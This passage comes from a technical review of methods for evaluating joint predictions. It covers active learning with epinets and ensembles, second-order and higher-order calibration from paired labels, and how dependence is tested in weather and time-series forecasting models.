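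Kirsch and colleagues suspect that simple sampling fails because the network has so many parameters. Reweighting can only use the masks already drawn. If hardly any of them predict all five labels well, a few masks get most of the weight, and averaging over many no longer helps. The researchers expect ordinary ensembles to have the same trouble sooner, because ensembles have far fewer members, but they didn't test this.

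The experiment covers one data set and one method, the one with the worst correlations in the cross-normalized comparison. Another method might update much better. Retraining is also a practical standard rather than the exact Bayesian answer, so the gap between updating and retraining doesn't directly measure the error in the joint predictions.

### Duplicated data sets

Kirsch and colleagues criticise dyadic sampling because it essentially tests updates on only two fixed examples at a time. They prefer to test models on active learning, either with several copies of every example in the data set or by letting the model choose the same example more than once. A model with poor joint predictions would waste labels on duplicates. This test is closer to a practical use of joint predictions, but it requires repeated training, and they did not run it in that paper.

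They also suggest that duplication would make random batches more correlated. In a large data set, the effect would be tiny. If there are 10,000 different images, two random draws show the same image at most one time in 10,000, however many copies of each there are. A batch of ten has 45 pairs, so at most about 0.45% of batches would contain a repeat. Duplication matters in active learning because copies have identical scores, so a method that scores examples one at a time will pick them together.

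Duplicated data share a weakness with dyadic sampling. A model could avoid the copies just by following the rule that identical inputs have identical labels, so testers would still need to check whether it chooses well among images that are merely similar.

Kirsch and colleagues also trace the original dispute to total correlation, which is small in random batches and larger in batches of related inputs. Both sides can therefore be right, and they mostly disagree about which batches to test on. Wang and colleagues choose distinct inputs with strongly correlated outcomes, which is closer to what the film service needs. Osband and colleagues repeat the same inputs, which is easier for classification and doesn't require a reference model to find related inputs.

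### Why plain ensembles get mixed results

The disagreement about plain ensembles is harder to settle. They ranked second of seven under cross-normalization but hardly beat a single network in the original Neural Testbed. Bayes by Backprop and dropout, which were in both studies, had about the same joint losses as the ensemble in the Testbed but ranked far below it under cross-normalization.

Several differences between the studies could explain this:

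- **Strength of disagreement.** Cross-normalization discards the overall size of a model's uncertainty. An ensemble could understate both its members' disagreement and the noise by the same factor and keep exactly the same correlations. A classifier in the Testbed gets no such correction.
- **Amount of data.** Prior functions helped most in the original Testbed when there were 30 training points or fewer, and some of its problems had only one. Wang and colleagues always trained on a fifth of a real data set, which may have left less for a prior to do.
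- **Noise estimates.** On real data, each network in their ensemble predicted its own noise level for every input, because the ensemble overfitted badly with constant noise. The other methods assumed constant noise, so the ensemble had extra flexibility.
- **Competitors.** Their comparison had no ensemble with prior functions. A plain ensemble could rank second among those seven methods and still be much worse than one with prior functions.

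Dwaracherla and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about prior functions. A neural network's training loss has many minima, unlike that of linear regression, so the members of a plain ensemble can differ. In their 2022 experiments on simulated data and CIFAR-10, plain ensembles improved on a single network, and adding prior functions and bootstrapping brought a further significant improvement. In the ImageNet results, joint loss also falls as plain ensembles grow.

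So plain ensembles probably capture some useful dependence, but less than they could. No study has varied the listed differences one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The ensemble's middling results in active learning are also a reason not to rely too heavily on its high cross-normalized rank.

### Choosing molecules and labels in 2025

Neither the cross-normalized ranking nor the ten-data-set comparison seems to have a successor from 2025 or 2026. Newer work on real data has mostly tested joint predictions by using them to make decisions. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* uses a model's predictions to simulate labels for unlabelled examples, then looks for the batch whose labels would most reduce uncertainty about a quantity of interest, such as another model's error. It reports that planning only one step ahead in this way beat simpler rules on simulated and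 real data.

Wang-Henderson and colleagues tested epinets in a search for molecules that block EGFR, a protein involved in some cancers. The system started with 100 molecules, then chose 25 more in each of 50 rounds and received their potency values. One method looked for the batch whose best molecule had the highest expected potency. This requires joint predictions because 25 similar molecules may all fail. The baseline used an ordinary network and picked the 25 molecules with the highest predicted potency.

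The table gives the average potency of the ten best molecules found, on a normalised scale where higher is better. An increase of 0.1 means roughly a fourteenth of the dose has the same effect.

| Method | Potency after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.830 |
| Ordinary network, highest predictions | 0.869 |
| Epinet, simple random prior network | 0.897 |
| Epinet, random prior network with wave-like features | 0.904 |
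| Epinet, pretrained prior network | 0.913 |

The epinet with the pretrained prior network matched the ordinary network's best molecule in about a fifth as many rounds. But joint predictions didn't always help. When the system instead maximised the chance that a batch contained the best molecule of all, the epinet with the simple prior network did slightly worse than the ordinary network over the whole run, although it was ahead at the end.

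Only 13,201 of the 46,000 molecules had real measurements. The rest were computer-generated. Their potencies came from a random function similar to those the pretrained network was trained to imitate, which may have given that network an advantage. The comparison also lacks a method that uses uncertainty about each molecule separately, so part of the epinets' advantage could come from exploring uncertain molecules at all rather than from predicting which ones are likely to fail together.

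A second experiment used real measurements for all 50,000 molecules. Choosing molecules with an epinet's joint predictions beat picking the highest predictions from the first round. The search became less efficient when Wang-Henderson and colleagues cut the sampled hypotheses from 5,000 to 10. They measured joint log loss only on simulated functions, so neither experiment shows whether a better joint log loss on real molecules predicts a better search.

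## Tests that use several independent answers to the same question

Tests with copied labels can favour a network that predicts too much agreement, but tests with two independent labels per input do not. If people split evenly over the rabbit-or-duck drawing, two people's labels will differ half the time, and a network that assigns zero probability to disagreement then has an infinite joint log loss. A network that treats the labels as independent, with even odds for each, has a loss of 1.39 nats on every pair.

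Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use X-rays to explain why one label isn't enough. Suppose a model gives many scans a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, with doctors evenly split, or half may clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. With only one doctor's opinion per scan, the data look the same in both cases, however many scans there are.

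A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan helps distinguish clear scans from ambiguous ones, because two doctors always agree on a clear scan. If the scans were ambiguous, the probability that the doctors would agree on ten in a row would be 1 in 1,024.

*Experts Don't Cheat* cites a 2020 theorem by Barber that generalizes the problem with single labels. Suppose each input appears only once, and a method gives valid 95% intervals for the true probability of "yes" without any assumptions about the true process. Then its intervals must also contain the label, coded as 0 or 1, 95% of the time. For ambiguous scans, the intervals would have to cover the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time, which would make them almost uninformative.

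### Second-order calibration

A model is *second-order calibrated* if, for each group of inputs it can't tell apart, it correctly reports the average and variance of the true probabilities. For a group of fair coins, the true probability of heads has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0. For an equal mixture of two-headed and two-tailed coins, the average is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.25. With more than two classes, the model also has to report correctly how the true probabilities of different classes vary together.

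As with ordinary calibration, a model can achieve this by putting every input in one group, as long as it reports the large variance in that group.

Nobody observes the true probabilities, but two labels are enough to estimate their variance. Let p be the true probability of "yes" for an input, p̂ the model's prediction, and y₁ and y₂ two independent labels coded as 0 or 1. Then

E[(y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂)] = (p − p̂)²

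because each factor averages p − p̂ and the labels are independent once the input is fixed. If the prediction is 0.5, the product is 0.25 when the labels match and −0.25 when they differ. It therefore averages 0 for fair coins and 0.25 for the mixture of two-headed and two-tailed coins.

Detecting a small variance takes many pairs. If the true probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1 around 0.5, the average product is 0.01, and it takes about 2,500 pairs for that average to reach twice its standard error. *Experts Don't Cheat* uses these products to correct a model's own variance estimates for yes/no outcomes. The resulting intervals for the true probability are valid without assumptions about the true process, but the paper's illustration used a million pairs.

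The name "second-order calibration" comes from an older method with a similar aim. *Second Order Calibration* (Muralidharan and Najmi, 2015) estimates how often people click on search advertisements, where each showing of an advertisement gives a new answer to the same question. Suppose a system predicts a click rate of 2% for many advertisements and shows each one 1,000 times. If every true rate were 2%, the number of clicks would have a variance of about 20. If the variance is 120, the extra 100 comes from differences between the true rates, which must have a standard deviation of one percentage point. This calculation needs a known model of the noise, and Muralidharan and Najmi assumed that clicks follow a Poisson distribution, whereas a method that uses pairs of labels only needs the two labels in each pair to be independent.

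### Predicting pairs of answers

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict one person's answer to a question, and then a second person's answer given the first. They call the second step cheating. Someone who knows the true probabilities gains nothing from seeing another person's answer, so if the first answer changes the model's prediction of the second, the model was missing something about the question. The training loss is the joint log loss of order 2, computed on two answers to the same input.

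They prove in Theorem 3.2 that if a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated in the ordinary sense, then its prediction for one answer, together with the covariance between its two predicted answers, is second-order calibrated. The converse also holds, so each second-order calibrated model corresponds to exactly one calibrated model of pairs.

If the true probability of "yes" for an input is p, two independent answers are both "yes" with probability p². Across a group of inputs that the model doesn't distinguish, a calibrated model must assign two yeses a probability equal to the average of p², and a single yes a probability equal to the average of p. The average of p² minus the square of the average of p is the variance of p. The same calculation for two different classes gives their covariance. Adding the product of the averages to the covariance recovers the prediction for the pair.

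To get the variance for an answer y, one scores the same answer twice, first on its own and then after telling the model that someone else gave it:

V(y) = p(y) × [ p(y | y) − p(y) ]

If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the variance is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If it doesn't change, the variance is 0.

| True probabilities in the group | First prediction | After seeing the same answer | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
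| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.083 |
| Half 0.11, half 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Half 0, half 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Johnson and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to turn the variance V into an interval. For at least 95% of inputs, the true probability is within √(V/0.05) of the prediction. That distance is 0.1 when V is 0.0005, but 1.7 when V is 0.15, which is useless because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. For a prediction of 0.5, the interval rules out some probabilities only if the standard deviation (√V) is below about 0.11.

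For longer answers, such as sentences, the ratio p(y) / p(y | y) is more useful. One minus this ratio is an upper limit on the chance that the true process would never give the answer y. If p(y) is 0.5 and p(y | y) is 0.8, the ratio is 0.625 and the limit is 37.5%. Like the intervals, this limit assumes that the model's pair predictions are calibrated, which training makes more likely but doesn't guarantee.

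### Photographs, digits of pi and a frozen lake

In 2024, Johnson and colleagues tested pair prediction on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, with each photograph labelled by at least 50 people. They trained every model on a related set with three labels per photograph, then trained it further on half of CIFAR-10H and tested it on the other half. The models without pair prediction were trained on the same labels, but as separate examples. In a harder version of the task, they added classes and scrambled the middle of each photograph.

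The table compares each model's average estimated variance with its actual squared error, using the many human labels as the truth. The last column for each task is the second-order calibration error, which compares these two quantities among cases with similar estimates. All figures are sums over the classes. SNGP is a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process.

| Method | Estimated variance | Squared error | Calibration error | Harder task: estimated variance | Squared error | Calibration error |
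|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, assuming no label noise | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.076 | 0.682 | 0.161 | 0.521 |
| Ensemble of 8 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.145 | 0.112 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.087 | 0.163 | 0.089 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.134 | 0.154 | 0.022 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.011 |

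Pair prediction had the lowest calibration errors on both tasks, with little or no loss of accuracy. The ensemble's squared error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its estimated variance stayed at 0.014 because its members were wrong in similar ways and so didn't disagree more.

The ImageNet tests with copied labels couldn't show whether the epinet's hypotheses disagree too much, but the CIFAR-10H test could. On CIFAR-10H they disagreed too little, with an estimated variance about a fifth of the squared error. This doesn't show whether they disagree too much on ImageNet, because Johnson and colleagues tuned every method on its marginal predictions, and an epinet tuned for joint predictions might have had a larger spread.

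The single network's estimate also shows how much of the uncertainty came from the labels. If its average predictions are right, subtracting the squared error of 0.065 from 0.142 leaves 0.077 for real disagreement between annotators, so two random annotators would label about 8% of the photographs differently. No one appears to have rerun this comparison in 2025 or 2026.

The second experiment used a language model with 19 million parameters, trained to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training answers were random true statements about the digit, and early digits came up more often than later ones. Johnson and colleagues sampled 120 statements for each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit set by the ratio. Filtering answers by the ratio did at least as well as filtering by their probability or by how many other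 sampled answers had the same meaning.

For digit 2,506, which the model hadn't learned, the ratio was 0.094 for a statement that spelled out "seven" and 0.53 for "That's an even number". These are close to the 1 in 10 chance that a random digit is seven and the 1 in 2 chance that it is even. For digit 236, which the model had learned, the ratio for "That's eight" was about 1. But a garbled answer about digit 2,506 got a ratio of 4,900, although a calibrated model's ratio could never exceed 1. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting answers whose ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

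This task suits the method unusually well because the limit on false answers is exact when an answer's true probability is either zero or a single fixed value, which is roughly the case here. If a model were also unsure about the usual style of an answer, the ratio would fall for true statements too.

In the third experiment, a model with 85 million parameters learned to imitate experts crossing a grid with a frozen lake. The experts always knew where the unsafe patch of ice was, but the model could see it only half the time. Ordinary imitation would lead the model to cross at random when it couldn't see the patch. The two experts in each training pair faced the same unsafe patch, so one expert's route helped predict the other's. When the patch was hidden, rejecting routes with a ratio more than 0.05 away from 1 removed the paths across the lake and kept those around it. When the patch was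 visible, the rule sometimes rejected safe routes as well.

### More than two answers

A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 doesn't determine the true probabilities. Half of them could be 0.11 and half 0.89, as in the table of variances, or 62.5% could be 0.8 and the rest 0. Both groups have the same average and variance, but only the second has inputs for which "yes" is impossible. A third answer distinguishes them, because the chance of three yeses is 35% in the first group and 32% in the second.

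Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to k answers per input. A model is *kth-order calibrated* if, within each group, it predicts the right distribution of tallies, such as two yeses and one no. Ordinary calibration is the case k = 1, and second-order calibration is k = 2. For yes/no questions, k answers per input determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ. As k grows, kth-order calibration approaches *higher-order calibration*, in which the model correctly predicts the whole distribution of true probabilities.

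The number of answers needed per input depends on what is being estimated. Pairs are enough for the average of p(1 − p), a common measure of noise, because it is half the chance that two answers differ. Entropy isn't a polynomial in p, so estimating it accurately takes more answers. For the whole distribution, Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the remaining error is at most the number of classes divided by 2√k, where k is the number of answers per input. The largest possible error on this scale is 2. With 100 answers per input, the bound is 0.5 for ten classes and 0.1 for two, and the latter is equivalent to an average error of 0.05 in the probability of "yes".

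They also give a way to add this information to an existing classifier. One groups inputs by the classifier's predictions, collects k answers for a sample of inputs from each group, and replaces the group's single prediction with the list of tallies. Their theorem on the required sample gives these figures for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability:

| Classes | Answers per input | Possible tallies | Inputs per group |
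|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 2 | 55 | 8,200 |
| 10 | 5 | 2,002 | 278,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 92,378 | 12.8 million |

Ahdritz and colleagues describe the resources required as growing with the number of classes to the power k, which is only an upper limit. Ten classes and ten answers give ten billion ordered sequences but only 92,378 tallies, because the order of the answers doesn't matter. With many classes, the test still requires far too many resources for most uses.

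The method may need less data in practice than the theorem suggests. In their test on CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues had about 5,000 photographs for 100 groups, or 50 per group on average. Their estimates of label noise still became more accurate as k increased, with a significant gain beyond k = 2. The photographs with the most model ignorance relative to noise showed objects from odd angles or in tight crops, and people found them easy. The noisiest were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures. They leave open whether a fixed labelling budget is better spent on more answers per input or on more inputs.

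### Measuring the calibration error

*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) studies how many pairs of independent labels it takes to find out whether a model is second-order calibrated for yes/no outcomes. Its calibration error is the average error in the model's estimate of p, the probability of a yes, plus the average error in its estimate of p². Measuring the second part requires pairs because the product of two independent labels averages p².

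Without further structure, the worst-case error of any such estimate may not shrink with more data, because a model may give almost every input its own score, leaving no group of inputs with the same score to average over. Sorting scores into a fixed number of groups, B, avoids this. With n pairs, the typical error is then of order √(B/n), or about 0.1 for 100 groups and 10,000 pairs.

Ciosek and colleagues instead add a little random noise to the model's reported average and variance. The noise blends inputs with similar scores, which makes the average label a very smooth function of the score that a polynomial can fit. They prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as (ln n)^1.5/√n, and that no method can beat 1/√n in general. Their method reaches the same rate for ordinary calibration, so checking the variance as well doesn't make the error shrink more slowly.

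The guarantee covers only the model with added noise, so people would have to use that model instead of the original. The guarantee is also weak at realistic sample sizes. For 10,000 pairs and one of the noise levels used in the experiments, the theorem's polynomial has about 142,000 coefficients. The experiments used much smaller polynomials, and these worked better than grouping.

The same fit can correct a model's reports. Ciosek and colleagues trained 20 networks on the same 24 simulated examples, so the networks' disagreement was only weakly correlated with the true variance (0.10). Correction with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74 and reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04.

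Ciosek and colleagues also looked for items on which two new workers would disagree, using 300 crowd-labelled items from the Weather Sentiment data set, with 20 votes each. Among the top 5% of items, correcting both reports found 46.4 disagreements per 100 items, compared with 30.9 from correcting only the average and 49.8 from knowing the vote shares. But the model's reports were artificial, built so that neither was informative without the other. The test shows that the correction can recover information about disagreement from a model's reports, but not that real models' reports contain it.

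A quick check, without the groups or the noise, is to compare the average of (y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂) with the average reported variance. This assumes only that the labels are independent, but it misses errors that cancel across inputs.

### Epistemic calibration from single labels

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a different criterion that appears not to need repeated answers. It calls a model *epistemically calibrated* if its average prediction is right among all inputs for which it reports the same distribution of probabilities. For an ensemble, these are inputs across which no member's prediction changes. Hoarau also gives an equivalent condition, which is that the average squared distance of the members' predictions from the true frequency equals the variance of those predictions.

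The second condition does not test the variance, despite how it sounds. If c is the true frequency and m is the members' average, their average squared distance from c is (c − m)² plus their variance, which equals the variance exactly when c = m. On a set of fair coins, an ensemble in which half the members always predict 0 and half always predict 1 is therefore epistemically calibrated, even though its variance is 0.25 and should be 0. An ensemble whose members all say 0.5 also passes on a mixture of two-headed and two-tailed coins.

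Hoarau proves what the paper calls an impossibility theorem: in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread of the predictions gives no information about the label beyond what the average gives. This follows almost directly from the definition, but it holds only for one label at a time. If a coin is flipped twice, for example, the spread can help a great deal in predicting whether the second flip will match the first.

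The criterion is still useful as a stricter form of ordinary calibration. It would detect a model whose 70% predictions are right on average but too high when its members disagree. In Hoarau's tests on CIFAR-10, dropout and a close relative did well, while random forests did worst among the methods designed to report this kind of variance. The criterion is hard to measure for large ensembles, because sorting the predictions of ten members into ten bins each gives ten billion combinations. Hoarau avoids this problem by clustering the predictions.

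### Where repeated answers fall short

Many questions can be answered only once. For example, we can't repeat a patient's illness to get a second answer about whether they recover. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that repeated answers are easier to get when people label data, or when a small model learns from a large one, which can answer the same question as often as needed.

Even when repeated answers are available, the method treats them as the truth. If every annotator mistakes a wolf for a dog, all the pairs of answers match, and the method finds no error in a model that confidently predicts "dog". Johnson and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the model is then expected to know anything the experts all know. But the method therefore measures how far the model's predictions are from the annotators' opinions, including their shared mistakes.

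How testers choose the pairs also matters. Suppose half of all hospitals put a cast on every doubtful fracture and half never do. If both opinions on a scan come from the same hospital, they always match, and the variance appears to be 0.25. If each opinion comes from a hospital chosen independently, the pairs match half the time, and the variance is 0. The first method treats the hospital's policy as information the model should have had.

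A variance estimate that is good on familiar inputs may also fail on unfamiliar ones. In a simulation with one input variable, Johnson and colleagues found that their pair model was overconfident outside the range of its training data. They suggest combining pair prediction with a method that detects unfamiliar inputs, as they did with SNGP.

For joint predictions, the main gap in these tests is that all the answers concern one input. Pair prediction and batches drawn from a single anchor both have this gap. Suppose two coins from the same maker are equally likely to be both two-headed or both two-tailed. A model can give the right average and variance for each coin, and the right probability for every sequence of flips of either one, but still treat the coins as unrelated. It would then give a probability of 0.25 to getting a head from each coin, when the right answer is 0.5. More flips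 of either coin alone would never reveal the mistake.

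## Weather and time-series forecasting systems

Weather records, unlike repeated answers to one question, can show whether a model links different outcomes correctly, because they cover thousands of places at the same moment. A power company, for example, needs to know the chance of weak wind at all its wind farms at once, which it can't work out from the chance at each farm alone. The drawback is that each day's weather happens only once, so each forecast can be checked against only one outcome.

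### A weather model trained one location at a time

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* presents FGN, a model Google DeepMind built in 2025. FGN forecasts global weather for 15 days in six-hour steps, each consisting of 87 million numbers. To make one step, the network takes the two latest weather maps and 32 random numbers, and different random numbers give a different possible future.

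During training, the network makes two forecasts of the same map, using different random numbers each time. If the forecasts for one variable at one location are x₁ and x₂ and the true value is y, the loss is an unbiased estimate of the CRPS:

½ |x₁ − y| + ½ |x₂ − y| − ½ |x₁ − x₂|

The total loss is a weighted average over all locations and variables, and each term involves only one location and one variable. A network could therefore reach the lowest possible loss even if its predictions got the dependence between locations and between variables completely wrong.

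In a simplified version of the network, the forecast at location i is its average plus aᵢ · z, where z is the list of 32 random numbers and aᵢ is a list of 32 weights. The length of the vector aᵢ is the standard deviation at that location, and the correlation between two locations is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The loss determines the lengths but not the angles. Reversing the vectors at half of the locations would change the sign of about half of the correlations without changing the loss.

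FGN's design makes such reversals unlikely. The same 32 random numbers affect the whole map, and the network applies the same learned weights at every point. Neighbouring points have nearly the same weather, so their forecasts respond to the random numbers in nearly the same way and rise and fall together. Distant points can respond to different combinations of the 32 numbers. The Google DeepMind researchers speculate that under such tight constraints, the easiest way for the network to get all the marginals right is to model the dependence too. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees this. A separate model for each location could minimise the same loss without any spatial dependence.

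The last stage of training also brings in some information about dependence, because FGN makes up to eight steps in a row, using its own forecasts as input. Suppose the next temperature at some place is the average of two current temperatures, each with variance 1. The next temperature's variance is 1 if those two are perfectly correlated and 0.5 if they are independent, so a marginal score on the second step can penalise wrong dependence in the first.

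To see how much multi-step training mattered, the researchers trained a smaller version of the model on single steps only. They compared it with GenCast, Google DeepMind's previous model, which learns the joint distribution of each weather map directly. The smaller version matched or beat GenCast on 91% of marginal scores and generally beat it on the joint tests. The dependence in the model's forecasts therefore can't come only from multi-step training.

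### Joint tests of the weather model

The main joint test uses areas from 120 to 3,828 km across. It averages a variable over each area in every forecast scenario, then scores these averages with the CRPS. The scores depend heavily on how errors at different locations are correlated. Suppose an area has 100 locations, the forecast error at each has a standard deviation of 1, and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of 0.71. A forecast that treated the locations as independent would give a standard deviation of 0.1, and its CRPS for the average would be 29% higher than with the correct value.

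They also scored the highest value in each area and two quantities that combine different forecast variables. One is wind speed, which depends on the eastward and northward winds. The other is the difference in geopotential (roughly, height) between the levels where the air pressure is 300 and 500 hPa, which is important for predicting tropical cyclones. The table gives FGN's average improvement over GenCast for 2023, with 56 scenarios from each model:

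| Quantity | Reduction in CRPS |
|---|---|
| Single variables at single locations | 6.5% |
| Averages over areas | 8.7% |
| Highest values in areas | 7.5% |
| Wind speed | 4.8% |
| Difference between pressure levels | 7.8% |

The improvements for wind speed and the pressure levels were 10.4% and 15.6% at short range, but only 1–2% at long range.

These results show that FGN's joint forecasts are good, but they don't measure how much better it models dependence than GenCast does. If FGN had the same correlations as GenCast and all its errors and spreads were 6.5% smaller, the CRPS of every area average would also fall by 6.5%. Better marginals could therefore explain most of the 8.7% improvement.

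The researchers also compared *power spectra*, which measure how much a map varies at each wavelength. A blurry forecast has too little variation at short wavelengths. FGN mostly avoided this for the full 15 days, but some variables had too much variation at wavelengths around 100 km. Some humidity maps also had visible honeycomb patterns that followed the network's internal mesh. The researchers suspect that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few, which could force false correlations between nearby points. A realistic spectrum is only weak evidence of realistic dependence, because shifting each wave in a map by a random distance would scramble every storm without changing the spectrum.

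### Why marginal training can work

FGN's success is consistent with the proof that marginal scores can't reveal dependence. Many joint distributions have the same marginal loss, and the network's design happened to favour a good one. The researchers had to run joint tests to find out that it was good.

*STIPP* (2026), on forecasts for the French Alps, says that marginal training isn't fundamentally guaranteed to capture dependence, but that there is growing evidence it works in weather forecasting. Weather models differ in how they add randomness. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) uses random changes to the network that affect the whole forecast consistently, while *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) describes AIFS-ENS, a model that draws separate noise at each of 40,320 points.

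Other developers account for dependence in the loss. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) warns that models trained on marginal CRPS tend to produce forecasts with too little fine detail. It adds a CRPS term for the strength of waves of different lengths, and reports that this removes the need to limit the number of random inputs. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) uses a similar loss for a regional model with a 2.5 km grid.

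Scoring waves can detect wrong correlations between locations for the same reason that scoring area averages can. If two outcomes each have variance 1 and a correlation of ρ, their sum has variance 2 + 2ρ, so a forecast with the wrong correlation gets the spread of the sum wrong. Each wave's strength is a weighted sum of the values at all locations, so its spread also depends on their correlations. But the loss scores each wave separately, so it can miss errors in how different waves vary together.

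### Changing only how samples combine

*Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* completely removes the effect of better marginals. It uses three time-series foundation models, large networks that can forecast new data without retraining. The models predict several related series at once, such as different economic indicators, but give only a separate set of quantiles for each series at each future time. The paper turns each set into a fixed list of 10, 50 or 100 values and changes only which values are combined in each scenario.

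Suppose a shop forecasts 90, 100 or 110 sales on Monday, all equally likely, and the same for Tuesday. If a low Monday is always followed by a low Tuesday, a middling one by a middling one and a high one by a high one, the possible totals are 180, 200 and 220. If 90 on Monday is instead followed by 100 on Tuesday, 100 by 110 and 110 by 90, the totals are 190, 210 and 200. The forecasts for each day are identical in both cases, but the chance of more than 215 sales over the two days is one in three in the first case and zero in the second.

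The researchers estimated correlations between the series from past data. For dependence over time, they assumed that correlation shrinks by a constant factor with each time step. They compared the resulting scenarios with scenarios that combined the same values at random, using 14 data sets of 3 to 28 series each. The table gives the average reduction in each score with ten scenarios. The variogram scores compare the gaps between pairs of outcomes, taken either from different series at the same time or from the same series at different times.

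| Forecasting model | Variogram score across series | Variogram score across time | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 3.2% | 17.1% | 2.5% |
| TimesFM-3 | 4.4% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| TiRex-2 | 3.2% | 18.9% | 2.5% |

With 100 scenarios, adding both kinds of dependence also lowered the CRPS for the highest value in the whole forecast by 26%. This matters to someone planning for peak demand, but each series was first put on a standard scale, so the figure is hard to translate into money.

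The variogram score improved on all 14 data sets when computed across time and on 11 when computed across series. Adding only dependence across series lowered the energy score by 0.02%, which is consistent with that score changing little, in relative terms, when correlations are wrong.

Across series, the estimated correlations beat both a single shared correlation and randomly rearranged correlations on 12 of the 14 data sets, so it helped to know which series are related. Across time, a fixed, strong correlation between neighbouring steps gave much of the improvement that an estimated one did. Most of the 17–22% gain therefore comes from dropping the assumption that consecutive values are independent, which few forecasters would make deliberately. The study contains no claim that it found the true dependence or improved any decisions.

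A smaller study by Vercellino (2026), in *WIRED*, compares sampling the same marginal predictions independently and through a copula. Averaged over four kinds of simulated data, the copula lowered the variogram score from 0.0114 to 0.0096. Series that really were independent provide a check for false gains, since the copula should not help there. Their scores were almost identical (0.01153 with the copula and 0.01150 without it).

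Vercellino also shows how joint scores alone can mislead. A much simpler method, which resampled past changes in each series independently, had a variogram score of 0.0092. It beat the more elaborate system, even though that system used a copula, because its marginals were better. Adding a copula to the simple method improved its score to 0.0083.

### Swapping correlations between weather stations

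Researchers can compare general rules for dependence by combining fixed values in different ways. Yi and Seo tested whether a model's correlations also fit the particular forecast they belong to. Their model predicts temperature, wind speed, humidity and two measures of air pressure at 96 South Korean weather stations, between 1 and 48 hours ahead. Each forecast is a joint normal distribution for the five variables at one station, so the test doesn't cover dependence between stations.

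They kept the means and variances of every forecast but gave it the correlation matrix from a different forecast. They did this 80 times for each trained model and test season, and averaged the results. They also tried removing the correlations or using one fixed matrix for each forecast range. The ranges in the table cover the different forecast ranges:

| Replacement for the model's correlations | Increase in joint log loss (nats per station) | Increase in CRPS of the pressure difference |
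|---|---|---|
| No correlations | 2.3 to 4.6 | Not given |
| One fixed matrix | 0.38 to 1.46 | 11% to 25% |
| Matrix from another station at the same time | 0.57 to 7.9 | 7.2% to 15.0% |
| Matrix from the same station on another date | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.2% to 1.6% |

For swaps between stations, the loss on the pressure difference was 7.2% at one hour and rose to 15.0% at 48 hours.

The difference between the pressure at the station and the pressure adjusted to sea level is a very sensitive test of the predicted correlation, because the two pressures are almost perfectly correlated. If each has a standard deviation of 1 hPa and their correlation is 0.995, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 hPa. Lowering the correlation to 0.98 doubles this to 0.2 hPa, and removing the correlation raises it to 1.41 hPa. In the actual forecasts, removing all correlations made the predicted spread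 of the difference 9 times as wide at one hour and 32 times as wide at 48 hours.

The largest loss from swapping stations, 7.9 nats, exceeds the largest loss from removing the correlations, 4.6 nats, so modelling dependence wrongly can again be worse than leaving it out. Yet on the pressure difference, swapping stations did less damage than using the fixed matrix, probably because log loss and CRPS penalise different mistakes. Making a normal forecast four times too narrow raises its expected log loss by 6.1 nats and its CRPS by 21%, while making it four times too wide raises them by 0.9 nats and 83%. The fixed matrix made the predicted pressure difference too wide, whereas another station's matrix will often make it too narrow.

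Swapping dates within a station worsened the results far less than swapping stations did, so most of what the model learned about dependence seems to concern lasting differences between stations. For example, the relationship between the two pressures depends on a station's height above sea level, which doesn't change from day to day.

The benefits also depend on what is being forecast. Yi and Seo looked at forecasts of unusually hot and dry conditions, which occur about 0.5% of the time. From 6 to 48 hours ahead, removing the model's correlations or replacing them with the fixed matrix improved the Brier score by 1.4% to 4.2%. The model's correlations were very good for the pressure difference but made these forecasts slightly worse.

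The comparison with the fixed matrix also depended on how the model represented pressure. In an earlier version, a minimum on the predicted variances made the pressure forecasts too uncertain, and the fixed matrix beat the learned correlations. Expressing the pressures as departures from each station's usual values reversed this result.

### Repairing separately calibrated forecasts

Physics-based weather models produce scenarios with realistic links between places, but their forecasts for individual places are often biased or too confident. Forecasters correct these errors with statistical calibration. *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors* (2026) explains that calibrating each variable separately loses the dependence in the original scenarios.

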